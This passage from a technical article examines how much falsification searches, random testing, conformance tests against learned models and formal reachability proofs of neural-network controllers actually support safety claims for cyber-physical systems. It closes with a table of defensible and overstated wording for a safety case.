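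Part-X's zero for CC4 is the most dangerous because nothing else in its results contradicts it. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations of CC4 in eight of ten runs, and the validator confirmed them. Even without those results, the 15,000 random simulations without a violation would have supported a better claim. By the 3/n rule, they show with 95% confidence that violations take up less than 0.02% of the input space, which is compatible with the violations the other tools found.

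Pedrielli and colleagues also describe the volume as the probability of falsification, and elsewhere as the probability that a failing input exists. Both descriptions are misleading. If 0.1% of the space fails, a failing input exists. The volume also doesn't measure how often the system fails in use. Random sampling never violated AT1 in 15,000 simulations, so its failing inputs take up less than about 0.02% of the space, but a driver who keeps the accelerator on the floor for 20 seconds violates it every time.

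### Matching a learned model, up to a number of states

When black-box checking ends without a counterexample, Pellen and colleagues describe the result as finding no evidence of a violation. A stronger claim needs a systematic set of conformance tests and an upper limit on the system's size.

Suppose the learned model has n states and the system has at most n + k. The tester brings the system to each known state, applies every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and then applies inputs that distinguish the model's states. If the outputs always match the model's, the system and the model are equivalent, so the system meets the requirement too. Sequences of this length are enough because a path can pass through at most k unfamiliar states before it repeats one.

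The number of longest middle sequences is |inputs|<sup>k+1</sup>. FalCAuN had six input symbols for the transmission, so k = 5 gives 6<sup>6</sup> = 46,656. The tester has to run these from every known state. For a model with 300 states, that makes about 14 million tests, or 162 days at one second each, not counting the inputs that distinguish the states. Raising k by one multiplies the total by six.

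The guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low by even one state. The six-step combination lock described earlier has six states, but it looks like a one-state machine until someone enters the right sequence. With ten input symbols and k = 5, the tests include all one million six-symbol sequences and find the failure, but with k = 4 they may all pass.

A car has no such limit, because its speed can take any value in a range and longer tests keep revealing finer differences. The assumption is more reasonable for software that switches between modes, if its designers can count the values it stores.

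For a short requirement, a tester may be able to avoid the assumption by running every input sequence. FalCAuN's six pedal settings give about 60 million ten-step sequences, which would take 70 days on one processor or 17 hours on 100 at a tenth of a second each. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same input, finding no violation proves that no sequence of those six settings, changed every two seconds, causes one in the simulator. The proof doesn't cover other settings, such as a throttle of 45, which is close to the value needed to violate AT6b.

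### Safety proved on a model

Reachability analysis can cover all the values between the tested ones, but only for a model whose equations are written by hand, and those equations can be wrong. A proof about a learned surrogate applies to the system only if the surrogate's error is bounded. The pessimistic safety estimates for a trained policy hold only for the MDP used to compute them.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) covers the competition for systems with nonlinear dynamics. In one problem, a car follows a planned path through a traffic scene, and the tools must prove that it hits no obstacle, stays on the road and never needs more steering or acceleration than the car can provide. The model allows for disturbances and measurement errors within fixed limits. Three of the six tools completed the proof: JuliaReach in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and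 DynIbex in 573.

The proof allows position errors of only up to 0.002 in each direction, which is 2 millimetres if the model uses metres, and most cars cannot measure their position that precisely. It covers only one scene, for the duration of the planned path. JuliaReach proved less than the problem required because it cannot handle disturbances that vary over time and treated them as unknown but constant. Its proof therefore does not cover a gust of wind that changes direction, although the results table lists "Yes" for all three tools.

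The proof software can also contain errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, which could make a computed set slightly too small, so tools such as Ariadne and DynIbex account for rounding. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, completed its proof for the traffic problem, but a bug from a software update made the proof fail the final check that the proved statement matched the original one, so Geretti and colleagues list no result for it. A safety case should include the same check, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is easy to overlook.

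### Controllers that are neural networks

The strongest claim in the opening table comes from analysing the actual controller together with a model of the machine. For a neural network, this adds a stage to each step of reachability analysis, in which the tool computes a set containing every command the network could give for the current set of states. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems of this kind. The results include:

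| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead starts braking | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | Reach a narrow band of heights and stay there, within 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Aircraft collision advice | Avoid a near collision for 10 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for one of four descent rates and found violations for the other three |
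| Pole balanced on a cart | Hold the pole upright and centred from 8 to 10 s | CORA proved it, but only from a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Stay under a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | CORA and JuliaReach could not decide |

The networks have at most five hidden layers, 12 inputs and about 1,000 neurons. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons. The tools could solve almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became considerably faster on several of them.

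A system described as "verified" may have been verified only for a narrow range of starting conditions. In the cruise-control problem, the tested car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2, and the car ahead starts between 32 and 32.2. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor requirement only after each of six starting ranges was shrunk to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's proof for the pole covers 40% of each of four ranges, or about 2.6% of the volume.

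The aircraft result in the table also depends on an assumption about the pilot. The requirement covers every acceleration a pilot might choose in response to the advice, but the tools did not check all the combinations. This result assumes that the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer to the other one at that step. Making the worst choice at each step does not necessarily lead to the worst outcome over ten steps. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration instead, the tools proved safety for two descent rates.

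The verdict can depend on how often the controller updates its command. On a pendulum problem, three tools proved the requirement for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, which can only analyse a controller that updates continuously, found a violation.

How a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. A team that expects to need a proof should plan for it before training the network.

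These models leave out perception. The controllers receive the machine's state as numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, while a real car has to estimate that distance from cameras, radar or lidar. A proof could assume that the estimate is never wrong by more than a stated amount. The team would then have to test separately how often the detector stays within that limit, and missing a pedestrian completely would violate the assumption. The models also leave out computer faults, worn brakes and any behaviour by other road users that the equations don't cover.

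### Wording for a safety case

To make a defensible claim, the team should state the requirement, the system version, the permitted inputs and the method, and give the assumptions in the same sentence as the result. It should also say where the tests ran. Lidén Eddeland notes that fully simulated tests cannot reveal hardware problems. The team should list every search it made, because finding no violation with one tool means little if another tool found one. The examples below use invented results, and R stands for the requirement.

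| Evidence | Wording a safety case can defend | Wording it cannot defend |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty directed searches, no violation | "Twenty searches of 1,500 simulations each found no violation of R on simulator version 4.2, with inputs held constant for five seconds at a time." | "The system meets R." |
| A test in every grid cell | "We tested at least one input in each of 10,000 cells. A failing region smaller than a cell could remain." | "We tested 100% of the input space." |
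| 15,000 uniform random tests, no violation | "With 95% confidence, less than 0.02% of the permitted input space violates R in the simulator." | "The chance of a failure on the road is below 0.02%." |
| A Part-X upper bound of zero | "Part-X's statistical model predicted no measurable failing region. Random tests put the limit at 0.02%." | "No failing inputs exist." |
| Conformance tests with k = 2 | "If the mode-switching software has at most two more states than the learned model, it meets R for the six listed inputs." | "We verified the learned model, so the software is safe." |
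| A closed-loop proof | "For the listed equations and starting states, with distance errors of up to 0.5 metres, this controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds." | "The car is formally verified." |
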